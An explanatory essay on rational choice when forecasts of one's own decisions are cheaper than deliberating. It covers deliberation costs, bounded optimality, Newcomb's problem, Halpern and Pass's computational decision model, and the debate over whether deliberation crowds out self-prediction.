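# Rational choice when predictions of your own behavior are cheaper than deliberation

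## Deliberation costs, predictions and the problems used to study them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person, a firm, a computer program) should choose between options, given what it believes and wants. Its standard methods assume that the agent has already worked out how good each option is. That work takes time, effort or computing power, and an agent can sometimes find out what it will choose using less of these than it would need to think the choice through.

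Suppose a woman has a job offer in another city and has to reply by this evening. She could spend an hour comparing salaries, rents and train times, or she could phone a friend who has known her for twenty years and ask what she will end up doing. The friend answers at once that she will take the job. If the friend is usually right about her, she has learned from a one-minute call what she would otherwise have learned only after an hour of deliberation.

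She has not yet decided, though. Hieronymi (2026) argues in *Prediction and Decision* that a prediction and a decision answer different questions. Anyone can ask whether she will take the job and look to the evidence for an answer, but only she can settle whether to take it, based on the reasons for and against. In Hieronymi's more extreme test case, neuroscientists put a chip in your brain and announce that at lunchtime they will make you decide to go for a walk, and you believe them. You still have to decide to go, because your belief alone will not get you walking. But you can take the forecast into account as you decide. You might set off early, for example, because you would rather not wait around for the scientists.

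### Expected utility, and why thinking comes free

On the standard account, a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For an option P with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

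V(P) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of a bet that loses €10 or wins €20 with equal chances. If utility is just money, the bet is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = €5. If the chance of losing is two thirds instead, the bet is worth zero, so the agent should prefer the first bet.

The formula has no term for the effort of filling it in. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon pointed out that economists had assumed their idealized chooser, "economic man", could compute well enough to find the best option every time. The assumption also comes from probability theory, which gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so an agent that obeys the theory already knows everything that follows from what it knows. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. In 1967 Leonard Savage, a statistician who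 did much to build the modern theory, noted that a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute that digit to comply with the theory, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Because the digit follows from the definition of π, a compliant agent is already certain of it and has no uncertainty to spend money resolving.

Savage suspected that any attempt to account for the effort of thinking would end in paradox. Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, finds two separate worries here, logical omniscience and a regress. The regress arises because, if thinking is an act that takes effort, the agent should first think about whether to think, which also takes effort, and so on without end.

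A simulation by Icard makes the regress look less serious. Its agents faced random decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 100, and estimated what to do by drawing samples from a model of the world. Each sample carried a penalty, as a minute of thought does. Seven agents each drew a fixed number of samples, between one and nine. The eighth checked the penalty first, used a crude five-step rule to choose how many samples to draw, and incurred the penalty of one extra sample for doing so. Over 100,000 runs it averaged 68.5, against 67.4 for the best of the others. The gain is small, and Icard supplied the rule instead of making the agent work it out, but the result shows that thinking about how long to think can be worthwhile if it takes little effort and the agent then stops.

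Icard accepts the consequence, odd at first, that an agent need not consult decision theory before every choice. Consulting it is itself deliberation, and some choices are not worth deliberating about.

### A charge or a limit

Deliberation cost is the time, money or computation an agent uses to work out which option is best. Modelers can represent it in two ways. They can reduce the agent's payoff with every step of thought, or they can set a hard limit and let the agent think without penalty until it is reached.

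Suppose the better of the woman's two jobs is worth $1,000 more to her than the other. She picks the better one 60% of the time with a snap decision and 90% of the time with an hour's thought, so the hour of thought is worth 0.3 × $1,000 = $300 to her. Under a charge, she should think if an hour of her evening is worth less than $300 to her, and otherwise make the snap decision. Under a limit, the $300 may not matter, because she can't think for an hour if the employer wants an answer in ten minutes.

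Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, trace the history of both approaches in game theory. In 1985 Abraham Neyman modeled players with limited computation as simple machines with a limited number of internal states. A year later Ariel Rubinstein let players choose such a machine and made their payoff depend on how many states it had. Halpern and Pass build on Rubinstein's approach, replacing the simple machines with full computer programs.

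Simon treated limits on computing as constraints on the chooser, like a top running speed, and proposed that people stop at the first option that is good enough. The statistician I. J. Good instead treated deliberation as a cost, and in 1971 defined "type II" rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs".

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian point out a weakness in Good's definition. Finding the best way to think about a single decision may be harder than making the decision. They propose optimizing the agent's program instead. An agent is "bounded-optimal" if its program does at least as well in its environment as any other program its hardware could run. The designer then does the hard work instead of the agent. Similarly, Halpern and Pass lower a player's payoff for running a program but not for finding out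 which program is best. They defend this for players with enough experience to know how the programs behave, which is reasonable, but the defense is much weaker for someone facing a problem for the first time.

Current work on resource rationality still uses both deliberation costs and limits on deliberation. Icard, in *Resource Rationality*, describes this approach as grounding choice in the rational use of finite resources. *The rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Callaway and Griffiths, 2026) is a book on the subject.

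### Who predicts, who pays and who finds out

A prediction of a choice can come from several sources, and it matters who spends the resources to make it and who hears it.

| Prediction | Who pays | Who learns the result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent forecasts its own choice (self-prediction) | The agent | The agent, before it chooses |
| Someone else forecasts the choice and tells the agent | The forecaster, or the agent if it buys the forecast | Both, before the agent chooses |
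| Someone else forecasts the choice and keeps quiet | The forecaster | The forecaster; the agent at most sees the effects |
| Someone proves from the agent's program what it will do | Whoever searches for the proof, sometimes the agent | Whoever finds the proof |
| Someone runs a copy of the agent and watches | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever watches |

The friend on the phone tells the woman the forecast. If she had instead asked herself what she usually does with offers like this one, she would have made a self-prediction. If the friend tells only her landlord, who then finds a new tenant, the forecast changes her situation even though she never hears it.

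Unlike other predictions, a proof of what an agent will do cannot be wrong, provided the reasoning is sound and the agent really runs the program in question. But *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains that an agent that can know its own behavior has difficulty working out what would happen if it behaved differently. The probability of a good result given an action is the probability of both divided by the probability of the action. If the agent is certain that it will not take the action, this is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

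In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) treats simulation as the model case of prediction. A predictor can find out whether someone will take some money by putting a replica of the person in a replica of the situation and seeing what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or just another person in the same position, and even a poor replica has some predictive power. A good replica may require a lot of computation. If a program takes a million steps to decide, an exact copy takes a million steps too.

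### Equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma

Other people's forecasts matter most in games, where each player's payoff depends on what the others do. The usual solution concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can get a higher payoff by changing strategy while the others keep theirs.

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of an equilibrium that the players would like to escape. In Lewis's version, two players sit in separate rooms and play once. Each may take $1,000 or decline it. If a player declines, the other receives $1 million.

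| | You take the $1,000 | You decline |
|---|---|---|
| **I take the $1,000** | $1,000 each | I get $1,001,000, you get $0 |
| **I decline** | I get $0, you get $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 each |

Whatever you do, I am $1,000 better off if I take the money, so taking it *dominates* declining. The same is true for you, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both of us to take the $1,000. We would each get a million if we both declined, but then either of us could gain another $1,000 by switching.

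Now suppose that we think alike and know it. If I decline, you very probably decline as well. My choice does not cause yours, but it is strong evidence of what you will choose. Philosophers disagree about whether I should act on this kind of evidence in Newcomb's problem.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised what is now called Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A clear box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast your choice, and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it forecast one-boxing. You do not learn the forecast until you have chosen.

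| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **You take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **You take both** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for one-boxing starts from the predictor's record. If the forecast is right with probability r whichever choice you make, one-boxing has an expected value of r × $1,000,000, and two-boxing has an expected value of $1,001,000 − r × $1,000,000. At r = 0.99, that is $990,000 against $11,000. One-boxing has the higher expected value whenever r is above 0.5005, so the predictor only needs to be slightly better than chance. For defenders of one-boxing, the main point is that people who take one box tend to leave rich.

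Two-boxers reply that the money is already in the box or it is not. Either way, both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone, and nothing you do now can change what the predictor did. This is the same dominance argument as in the prisoner's dilemma. Nozick supports it with a parallel case, which Gardner printed in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 *Scientific American* column. A man does not know which of two men was his father. One of them carried a gene that kills people in their thirties and also inclines them to scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but choosing the academic life would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick thinks it would be "perfectly wild" to take up baseball for that reason, since the choice cannot change who his father was.

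The parallel is good, but it does not complete the argument. Nozick admits that anyone who uses an easy case to settle a hard one must also explain why the hard one seems harder. Of the first 148 readers who wrote in to solve the problem, 89 would take one box, 37 would take both, and 22 proposed some form of cheating or rejected the set-up as impossible.

Philosophers have since developed this disagreement into rival theories. Under evidential decision theory, an agent weighs each outcome by its probability given the act, which leads to taking one box. Under causal decision theory, the agent considers only what the act causes, which leads to taking both. When one-boxers point to their winnings, causal theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, some of them also grant that it would be rational to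 cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand, even though one-boxing itself is irrational. This concedes quite a lot to one-boxers, because the predictor bases the payout on that disposition.

Lewis, a two-boxer, showed that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. I get my million if and only if you decline your thousand, and your choice serves as a forecast of mine if we are at all alike. The 0.5005 threshold applies here too, to the average of two beliefs, one for each thing I might do, so the two arguments can still conflict when you are a bad replica of me. The forecast can happen before, during or after the choice, so long as the choice has no influence on it. Nozick's problem puts no limit on the predictor's computing time, and a predictor with such a limit has to be treated separately.

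### Relying on a prediction

When someone can forecast an agent's choice, as in the case of the woman with the job offer, may the agent rely on the prediction, and does relying on it change what the prediction is worth?

Hieronymi warns against confusing what is certain with what is outside your control. A patient with a 30% chance of developing a fatal genetic illness faces an uncertain outcome, but no decision will change it, so the patient can only plan around it. A woman may be quite sure that she will take a job, yet whether she takes it still depends on her deciding to.

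Relying on a forecast of your own bad choice is harder to judge. Professor Procrastinate, a stock character in this literature, knows that he will never finish a review, and does well to decline the invitation. Pierre, a character of the philosopher Stephen White's, knows that he will eventually betray a friend's secret, so he tells it now, while it will impress the right people. That looks like an excuse. But if Pierre tells it now because it would do far more damage later, both White and Hieronymi find the reasoning acceptable. The two cases differ in how Pierre uses the forecast, since he believes it in both.

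The second question is how accurate the forecast is and what its accuracy is evidence of. Suppose the woman has always taken her hour to think, and the friend has always been right because he could guess what she would decide. She picks the better job 90% of the time after that hour, so following the friend's forecast gives her the same 90% and saves the hour. But suppose she makes a habit of this, and the friend notices and stops trying to guess what she would have decided after an hour's thought. If she does whatever the friend predicts, either "you will take it" or "you will turn it down" would come true. The friend's record stays perfect, but it is no longer evidence that the predicted choice is the better one. If she instead hated being predictable and did the opposite of what people expected, the friend could not tell her a correct forecast at all.

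## The prime-number question: paying for an answer instead of working it out

Before phoning her friend, the woman with the job offer has to judge what an hour of her time is worth and how much she would lose if the friend were wrong. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) models a single agent that has to make judgments like these. Its main example is a quiz question.

Someone gives you a large number and asks whether it is prime, and you have no computer. You win $1,000 for a correct answer and lose $1,000 for a wrong one. You can also pass and collect $1. A logically omniscient agent would never pass, because it would already know the answer. Halpern and Pass think many people would pass on all but the easy numbers.

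If you care only about the average number of dollars, passing is best only when you are almost exactly undecided about whether the number is prime. If you think it is prime with probability p, answering "prime" is worth 2,000p − 1,000 dollars on average, which beats the sure dollar from passing whenever p is above 0.5005. Answering "not prime" beats it whenever p is below 0.4995. Only about one in 27 of the numbers below 2⁴⁰ (roughly 1.1 trillion) is prime, so if you know the questioner picked one at random, it makes sense to answer "not prime" without thinking. Passing is reasonable if you can't afford to lose $1,000, or if you suspect the questioner of choosing a number that is hard to judge.

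### Choosing a program instead of an answer

In Halpern and Pass's model, the agent chooses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program, and the machine gives the answer. Their *computational decision problem* has eight parts.

| Part | What it is | In the prime-number question |
|---|---|---|
| States (S) | What the agent is unsure about | Whether the number is prime, and how each machine will behave |
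| Types (T) | The information the agent starts with | The number, which is below 2⁴⁰ |
| Actions (A) | The possible answers | "Prime", "not prime" or "pass" |
| Probability (Pr) | The agent's beliefs about states and types | For example, a 2/3 chance that a machine will finish in time |
| Machines (M) | The programs the agent can choose from | Various tests for primes |
| Complexity function (C) | What it costs to run a machine | 0 if it finishes within 2²⁰ steps (about a million), otherwise 10 |
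| Output function (O) | The answer a machine gives in each state | "Prime", "not prime" or "pass" |
| Utility (u) | The payoff, including the cost of computing | 10 for a correct answer or 1 for a pass, minus the complexity |

The expected utility of a machine M is the average of its payoffs over all states s and types t, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(M) = Σ Pr(s, t) · u(s, t, O(M, s, t), C(M, s, t))

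Halpern and Pass give no figure for a wrong answer in this version, but a loss of 10 would match the dollar version. Suppose the agent thinks the number is as likely to be prime as not, and has three machines. The first passes immediately, which is worth 1. The second runs a thorough test that is always right but finishes in time only a quarter of the time, so it is worth ¼ × 10 = 2.5. The third tries a few quick checks, which settle the question 30% of the time, and otherwise passes. It is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7, so the agent should choose it. Halpern, Pass and Seeman use the same reasoning in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2018) to defend "quick-and-dirty" programs that are usually right and give up early.

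### States in which arithmetic comes out wrong

The strangest part of the model is that its states need not all obey arithmetic. The number 91 looks prime, but it is 7 × 13. If every state had to obey arithmetic, 91 would be composite in all of them, and the best machine for 91 would print "not prime" and stop, since it would always be right and take almost no computation. As Halpern and colleagues point out, every number has a trivial machine like this, but it is no use to an agent that does not know which answer to print.

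The model includes states in which 91 is prime or a machine stops after fewer steps than it really takes. Philosophers call these "impossible" possible worlds. An agent that is 60% sure that 91 is prime gives a total probability of 0.6 to the states in which it is prime.

This solves the problem of logical omniscience by dropping the rule that every logical truth has a probability of 1. But Halpern and Pass don't replace it with another standard for which beliefs about arithmetic are reasonable. By their definition, an agent that is 99% sure that 91 is prime can still maximize expected utility by acting on that belief, even though the belief is wrong and the agent could have checked it in seconds.

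Alternatively, the agent can choose its machine before it sees the number. The machine that always prints "not prime" then has to be judged on all the numbers the agent might receive. If computing doesn't lower the agent's utility, it makes no difference whether the agent chooses before or after seeing the number. If it does, the order can matter a lot, because there may be no fast machine that does well on every number.

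### Half the combination to a safe

Decision theorists already had a way to calculate the value of information. Suppose an investor can buy a bond that is always worth 1, or a stock worth 3 with probability 2/3 and −4 with probability 1/3. The stock is worth 2/3 on average, so she buys the bond. If she could find out the stock's value before choosing, she would buy the stock when it is worth 3 and the bond otherwise, for an average of 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 1 = 7/3. The information is therefore worth 7/3 − 1 = 4/3.

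This method fails when the information only makes a computation easier. In Halpern and Pass's example, a safe contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000, and learning it is worth $1,000,000. The combination is 40 binary digits long, so there are 2⁴⁰ possibilities, and the agent has time to try 2²⁰ of them. Someone offers to sell the first 20 digits. These digits leave each of the 1,000 numbers as likely as before, so by the usual calculation they are worthless.

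In the computational model, the twenty digits are worth nearly the whole million dollars. Without them, the agent's 2²⁰ tries have a 2⁻²⁰ chance of opening the safe, and that chance is worth about 95 cents. With them, only 2²⁰ combinations remain, and the agent has time to try them all. Each digit doubles the chance of success, so the first adds only about 95 cents, while the twentieth raises the chance from one half to certainty and adds $500,000.

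Halpern and Pass call this the *value of computational information*. If the agent may receive any of several messages m, the value is

Σ Pr(m) · max EU(M given m) − max EU(M)

where each maximum is taken over the available machines. It is the usual formula with machines in place of actions. (If there are infinitely many machines there may be no best one, and Halpern and Pass then use the least upper bound.) In the prime-number question, suppose the agent can do little better than pass, for a payoff of about 1. Learning of an algorithm that is always right and fast enough would raise that to 10, so the news is worth about 9. If the questioner picks numbers at random, the agent already earns more than 9 by always answering "not prime", and the algorithm adds less than 1.

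The formula lets the agent pick a new machine after it hears the message, but leaves out the computation needed to work out what the message means. Halpern and Pass therefore treat conversations separately. Suppose an agent wins 100 for guessing a number between 1 and 100. Someone who will answer seven yes-or-no questions is worth 99 to the agent, because seven questions are enough to find the number. Another informant sends the product of two large primes and reveals the number only if the agent can factor the product. If computing doesn't reduce the agent's payoff, this informant is also worth 99. If factoring would reduce the payoff by more than the prize, the informant is worth nothing.

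### When to copy a forecast

A forecast of your own choice is like the first 20 digits of the combination. The friend tells the woman nothing new about the job, the rent or the trains, but the forecast may save her an hour of comparing them.

Take an invented case. Deliberating costs 3 and always finds the better of two options. A forecast costs 0.5, and choosing the worse option loses 20. With probability q, the forecast matches what the agent would have chosen after deliberating. An agent that buys the forecast and copies it pays 0.5 and risks losing 20 with probability 1 − q. Copying is cheaper than deliberating if

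0.5 + 20(1 − q) < 3

which means that q must be above 0.875. More generally, q must be above 1 − (D − F)/L, where D is the cost of deliberating, F the price of the forecast and L the loss from a mistake. At q = 0.95, copying costs 1.5 on average, half as much as deliberating, and the agent should pay up to 2 for the forecast. If a mistake cost 200 instead of 20, q would have to be above 0.9875.

Copying the forecast is more attractive when deliberation is imperfect, as it usually is. Suppose the agent picks the worse option 10% of the time even after deliberating, and the forecaster's errors are independent of the agent's. Some of the wrong forecasts will then happen to name the better option. The extra loss from copying falls from 20(1 − q) to 16(1 − q), and the threshold falls to about 0.84.

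The forecast also has to beat a snap decision, which costs nothing. If we again assume that deliberation is always right, an agent whose first instinct is right more than 85% of the time should not deliberate. It should buy the forecast only if the forecast is right at least 2.5 percentage points more often than the agent's instinct.

### A record that stops being evidence

The agent could measure q only while it was still deliberating. It reached its own conclusions, compared them with the forecasts and found, say, that 95 out of 100 matched. Once it starts copying the forecasts, the match is automatic, as it was for the woman who did whatever her friend predicted.

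Suppose the forecaster then becomes careless, and only 60% of the forecasts match what the agent would have concluded. Copying now costs 0.5 + 20 × 0.4 = 8.5 per choice, nearly three times as much as deliberating, but the agent can't tell this from the record. The forecasts can also get worse even if the forecaster remains careful. A forecaster that learns from the agent's past choices will soon be learning from its own copied forecasts, and it will miss any change in what the agent would have wanted.

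The agent can guard against this by deliberating before it looks at the forecast in some randomly chosen cases. If it does so one time in ten and still buys the forecast for comparison, its average cost at q = 0.95 rises from 1.5 to 1.7, which is well below 3. But with so few checks, the agent would be slow to notice a decline in q. If q fell to 0.8, copying would cost more than deliberating, but the agent would expect to find only two mismatches in 100 choices, compared with one or none at q = 0.95. It can also learn from visible outcomes, such as a job that turns out badly, though often much later.

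### Relying on a decision you have already made

People also save effort by sticking to what they decided earlier. The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser found that when Harvard offered its professors new health-care options, older professors who already had a plan chose the new options much less often than new professors did. Halpern and Pass suggest that this can be rational, since someone who is fairly happy with a plan may not find it worthwhile to analyze other plans.

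Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, asks when it is rational to act on an earlier decision without reopening it. On Ferrero's view, the decision gives you what the philosopher Joseph Raz called an exclusionary reason, which is a reason to leave other reasons out of account. You can skip the weighing because you have already done it. But you are justified in this only if four conditions hold:

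- You were not irrational or weak-willed when you decided.
- You are in no better position to deliberate now than you were then.
- You decided in light of what you care about now.
- You can reasonably expect that you would reach the same conclusion if you deliberated again under conditions as good as the earlier ones.

A professor who chose a health plan before having children may well fail the third condition. Under the fourth, if you are too nervous to deliberate well, you can still rely on a decision you made when calm, provided you would make it again if you were calm now.

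The expected agreement in the fourth condition looks a lot like q, but Ferrero denies that it is just a prediction of what you would decide. When you act on an earlier decision, you can explain why by citing the reasons you weighed at the time. A forecast may not rest on any such weighing. The friend's only basis for predicting that the woman will take the job may be that she has never turned down an offer. That forecast could be correct and still give her no reason to take the job. A forecast of what she would conclude after an hour's thought is closer to what Ferrero requires, but she would still have to be able to see that hour of thought as her own reasoning at its best.

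Ferrero's account allows some copying. People can let habits and other automatic processes replace their own judgment, as long as the results are reliable and they don't mind that the choice was not directly theirs. Ferrero thinks they would mind when signing a contract or saying "I do" at a wedding. People can also adopt a general policy that sometimes gives a worse answer than full deliberation, if it saves enough effort. The break-even rule is such a policy, since at q = 0.95 the agent accepts one wrong choice in twenty.

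This seems the best defense of copying a forecast, though it works better for choosing a restaurant than for moving to another city. Keeping to a policy also means relying on an earlier decision to adopt it, and Ferrero expects a rational agent to reopen a decision when there is reasonable doubt about it. A run of mismatches in the random checks would be a reason for such doubt.

### Who pays for choosing the machine?

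In Halpern and Pass's model, running a machine lowers the agent's utility but comparing the machines does not, although the complexity function can include how hard a machine is to find. The agent doesn't have to know each machine's complexity for certain, but to choose one it needs probabilities for how long each will take and whether its answer will be right. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that calculating these probabilities takes computation too. The break-even rule also leaves out the work of applying it, since someone has to estimate q and the loss from a mistake. In the example above, the agent can gain at most 2.5 by copying instead of deliberating, so an agent that loses 3 working out whether to copy would have done better to deliberate straight away.

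If the model also counted the effort of this step, it would lead to a regress of thinking about whether to think. Thorstad (2022) illustrates the regress in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* with the problem of deciding how much to save for retirement, D₀. You can decide in different ways, so you also face D₁, which includes choosing a method. You can choose a method in different ways too, which gives D₂, and so on.

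Some economists have tried to solve the whole series of problems at once. Barton Lipman extended the series until it converged on a final problem that includes every way of deliberating, which typically takes uncountably many steps. Philippe Mongin found that a solution exists only if the agent's method picks the same action whatever the facts are, and so ignores all evidence. Thorstad doubts that such problems have much to do with the ones that agents with limited time and ability face.

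In *Thinking Ahead*, Bolton and Faure-Grimaud (2005) propose a way to decide when to stop thinking. In their model, an investor can think about future decisions before investing, but thinking takes time and delays the returns. If she faces only a few future decisions, she should plan for all of them. If she faces more, she should think through the important ones and then invest. If she faces very many, she should act at once on her best guess and think about each later decision when it comes up. This is sensible advice, but the investor has to recognize which of these situations she is in. Bolton and Faure-Grimaud solve a mathematical problem to find when she should stop thinking, and their model leaves out the time she would need to solve it herself.

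Thorstad proposes judging each level separately. Most people face only the first few levels, because they can't deliberate at the higher ones or would gain nothing from it. An action is rational if it is the best one available, and a method is rational if it is the best one after accounting for the time and effort it takes, so a rational method can produce an irrational action. Thorstad's example is the well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. Their answer and the shortcut they took to it are both wrong, but it may still have been rational not to double-check every easy-looking sum. Similarly, an agent can be right to copy forecasts even if one of the choices it copies is wrong.

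Russell and Subramanian stop the regress with bounded optimality, which means looking for the best program the agent's hardware can run instead of the best way to think about each decision. A best program always exists because the hardware can hold only a finite number of different programs, but it can be hard to find. A chess computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any of 2 to the power of about 67 million programs, and Russell and Subramanian say they have not yet identified the best one.

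They can identify the best program in simple cases, where it has to choose from a fixed list of rules, each with a known quality and running time. If every second carries the same penalty, the best program is the single rule with the highest quality after subtracting its total time penalty. The break-even rule applies this result to two rules, deliberating and copying, with time penalties of 3 and 0.5. If the deadline is unknown, the best program may run several rules in sequence. For example, the woman could phone her friend first, so that she has an answer ready, and then deliberate until the employer calls.

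Russell and Subramanian concede that strict bounded optimality will probably be hard to achieve for more complex agents. They offer a weaker standard, under which a program is good enough if it would do as well as any rival once its own machine were made faster by some fixed factor. They also show how an agent's designer can learn the quality of each rule from experience, as long as the agent's problems keep coming from the same source in the same proportions. They note that little is known about cases where the agent's learning changes the problems it meets later. The break-even rule has a similar difficulty, because an agent that starts copying forecasts can change how good they are.

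## Betting on your own decision while you are still making it

If 95 of the friend's last 100 forecasts were right, and he now predicts that the woman will take the job, she seems entitled to be about 95% sure that she will. That number is an *act credence*, the probability an agent assigns to taking an option while still deciding whether to take it. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn, starting in 1977, and Isaac Levi, starting in the 1980s, argued that people should have no act credences until they have decided, a view Levi summarized as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

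*Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) splits the slogan into two theses. The weak thesis is that an agent choosing among options gives none of them a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The strong thesis is that the agent gives them no probabilities at all. The woman's 95% is compatible with only the weak thesis. Both theses allow her friend to predict what she will do.

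The strong thesis could mean that act credences are incoherent, or only that they are useless. Rabinowicz took Spohn and Levi to be claiming incoherence. Levi denied this in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), writing that an agent can have act credences and be consistent, but that they are "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned", a by-product that makes no difference to it.

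### What the price of a bet reveals

The betting argument starts from the standard way of measuring a probability. If you would pay up to 45 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, you are 45% confident of rain. The method works because buying the ticket doesn't affect the weather.

Suppose option A is worth 10 to you and option B is worth 8, so you would normally do A. Someone offers you a bet that costs 1 and pays 5 if you do B.

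| | Do A | Do B |
|---|---|---|
| **Take the bet** | 10 − 1 = 9 | 8 − 1 + 5 = 12 |
| **Refuse the bet** | 10 | 8 |

Taking the bet and doing B is your best option, even if you were sure a moment ago that you would do A. You accept because the bet makes B worth doing, not because of how likely you thought you were to do B.

The price you would pay for a bet on B is no better a measure of your credence that you will do B. With a prize of 5, you come out ahead at any price below 3, which would make your credence 3/5, or 60%. With a prize of 50, you would pay up to 48, which would make it 96%. With a prize of 2, you would pay nothing, which would make it zero. These can't all be your credence. In Spohn's words, the agent's readiness to bet depends "only on his gain".

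In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019), Liu and Price find the same gap in Frank Ramsey's 1926 method for deriving a person's probabilities from their choices among bets. A bet on your own present act only adds a reward to that act, so the method can't assign the act a probability. Ramsey wrote that we don't try to discover whether we will do such an act, because we can make it true or false that we do it.

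Levi's version uses a bet on the better option. If a bet pays 5 when you do A, you can pay up to 5 for it, because you can do A and get your money back. Your betting rate for A is then 5/5, which means you are certain you will do A. But Levi also holds the weak thesis, so an option is not open to you if you are certain you won't take it. That rules out B and leaves A as your only option. The same would happen in every decision, so a theory of rational choice would never have a bad option to rule out. Levi calls this "death to any non trivial account of rational choice", and he avoids it by giving up act credences.

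### Replies to the betting argument

Rabinowicz accepts that betting rates can't measure act credences, but denies that this is a reason to think there are none. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) gives an everyday parallel. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if a million dollars depended on it. The bet would change the confidence it was meant to measure, but he still has an opinion before anyone offers him the bet.

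Rabinowicz also designs a bet that doesn't disturb the choice. You commit to a bet on B with a price of 1 and a prize of 5, without knowing whether you will have to buy it or sell it. Buying would give you a reason to do B and selling a reason to avoid it, so if you have no idea which it will be, your incentives don't change. If you are cautious and judge the offer by its worse side, you will accept only if your credence in B is exactly 1/5, because at any other credence one side loses on average. Rabinowicz admits that people are hardly ever this ignorant about which side they will get.

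His objection to Levi is that being willing to do two things together doesn't make you willing to do one of them alone. A driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but she shouldn't accelerate if she isn't sure that she will change lanes. Similarly, you may be willing to bet on A and do A, but unwilling to pay 5 for the bet while you still doubt that you will do A.

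Levi answers that an agent with a real choice can choose "bet and do A" as a single option. If the agent has to judge the bet alone, it no longer treats A as something it controls, and it has stopped deliberating. This answer works for an agent that settles everything at once. It is less convincing if the agent has to accept or refuse the bet at noon and will still be deciding between A and B in the evening.

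Hájek questions a different step, pointing out that an agent can be certain it will choose rationally without knowing which option that will be. It deliberates to find out, and until it finishes, it may still choose the worse option. If it could see the best option immediately, it would have nothing to deliberate about, and Hájek suggests that the slogan should then be "rationality crowds out deliberation". His reply succeeds for an agent that has to spend time or money to learn that A is worth 10 and B is worth 8, but Levi's agent already knows this.

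### Are act credences any use?

Spohn's other argument does not depend on bets. He wrote that the decision maker picks the act he likes most, "be its probability as it may". White agrees in *Self-Prediction in Practical Reasoning*, and gives the example of someone wondering whether to get up. She judges that she will probably stay in bed, but this gives her no reason either to stay there or to get up. If it persuaded her to get up, she would no longer be likely to stay in bed, so she would no longer have that reason to get up.

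James Joyce, a leading causal decision theorist, also thinks it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should". But Liu and Price report that he considers act credences compulsory, because we need them to explain how deliberation leads to action. In Joyce's model, an agent that comes to see A as the better option grows more confident that it will decide on A, and once it is certain, it has decided. These beliefs are self-fulfilling, so the agent needn't base them on evidence about how it usually behaves.

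Hájek lists other uses for act credences:

- Richard Jeffrey's version of evidential decision theory has to divide by the probability of an act to find how likely a result is given that act.
- Causal decision theorists need act credences when the agent thinks that its choice is correlated with facts that determine what each act would cause.
- Game theorists use them to define some kinds of equilibrium. In a "trembling hand" equilibrium, for example, players allow for a tiny chance that anyone, themselves included, will slip and make the wrong move.
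- Brian Skyrms and Frank Arntzenius treat deliberation as a series of changes in act credences. The agent works out the expected utility of each option, becomes more confident that it will take the ones that look good, and repeats this until its credences settle.
- Credences record how uncertain someone is, whether or not they help with a decision.

The list won't persuade Levi, who is willing to give up some of these theories. He rejects both Jeffrey's theory and causal decision theory where the two conflict, and he denies that Newcomb's problem, as usually described, is a proper decision problem. If you know only how often each forecast comes true, you also need the probability of each forecast to work out what your choice is evidence of. Together these figures fix the probability of each choice. You can avoid assigning probabilities to your choices by starting from the probability of each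 forecast given each choice. Rabinowicz defends evidential decision theory similarly, by letting the agent have conditional probabilities without act credences.

Rabinowicz suggests a use for act credences that matters more when thinking takes time and effort. If an option looks unattractive and you are unlikely to choose it, you can spend less time on it. Act credences then help you decide what to think about, even if they don't help you decide what to do. Spohn replied that decision theory is not a theory of the process of deliberation, and that no adequate theory of that process exists. His reply defends a theory that ignores the time and effort thinking takes, but an agent with limited time still has to divide it somehow.

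### How much of the dispute is about words

Hájek complains that, on the strong thesis, a person's act credences would have to disappear when she started deliberating and come back when she finished, without any new evidence. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that this kind of gap is common. Before lunch, Miss Marple was 75% sure that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is still thinking it over. It would be misleading to report that she is 75% sure, but she has no new figure yet. She has a credence now only if the word covers a number she remembers from this morning, and not just a number she would act on now.

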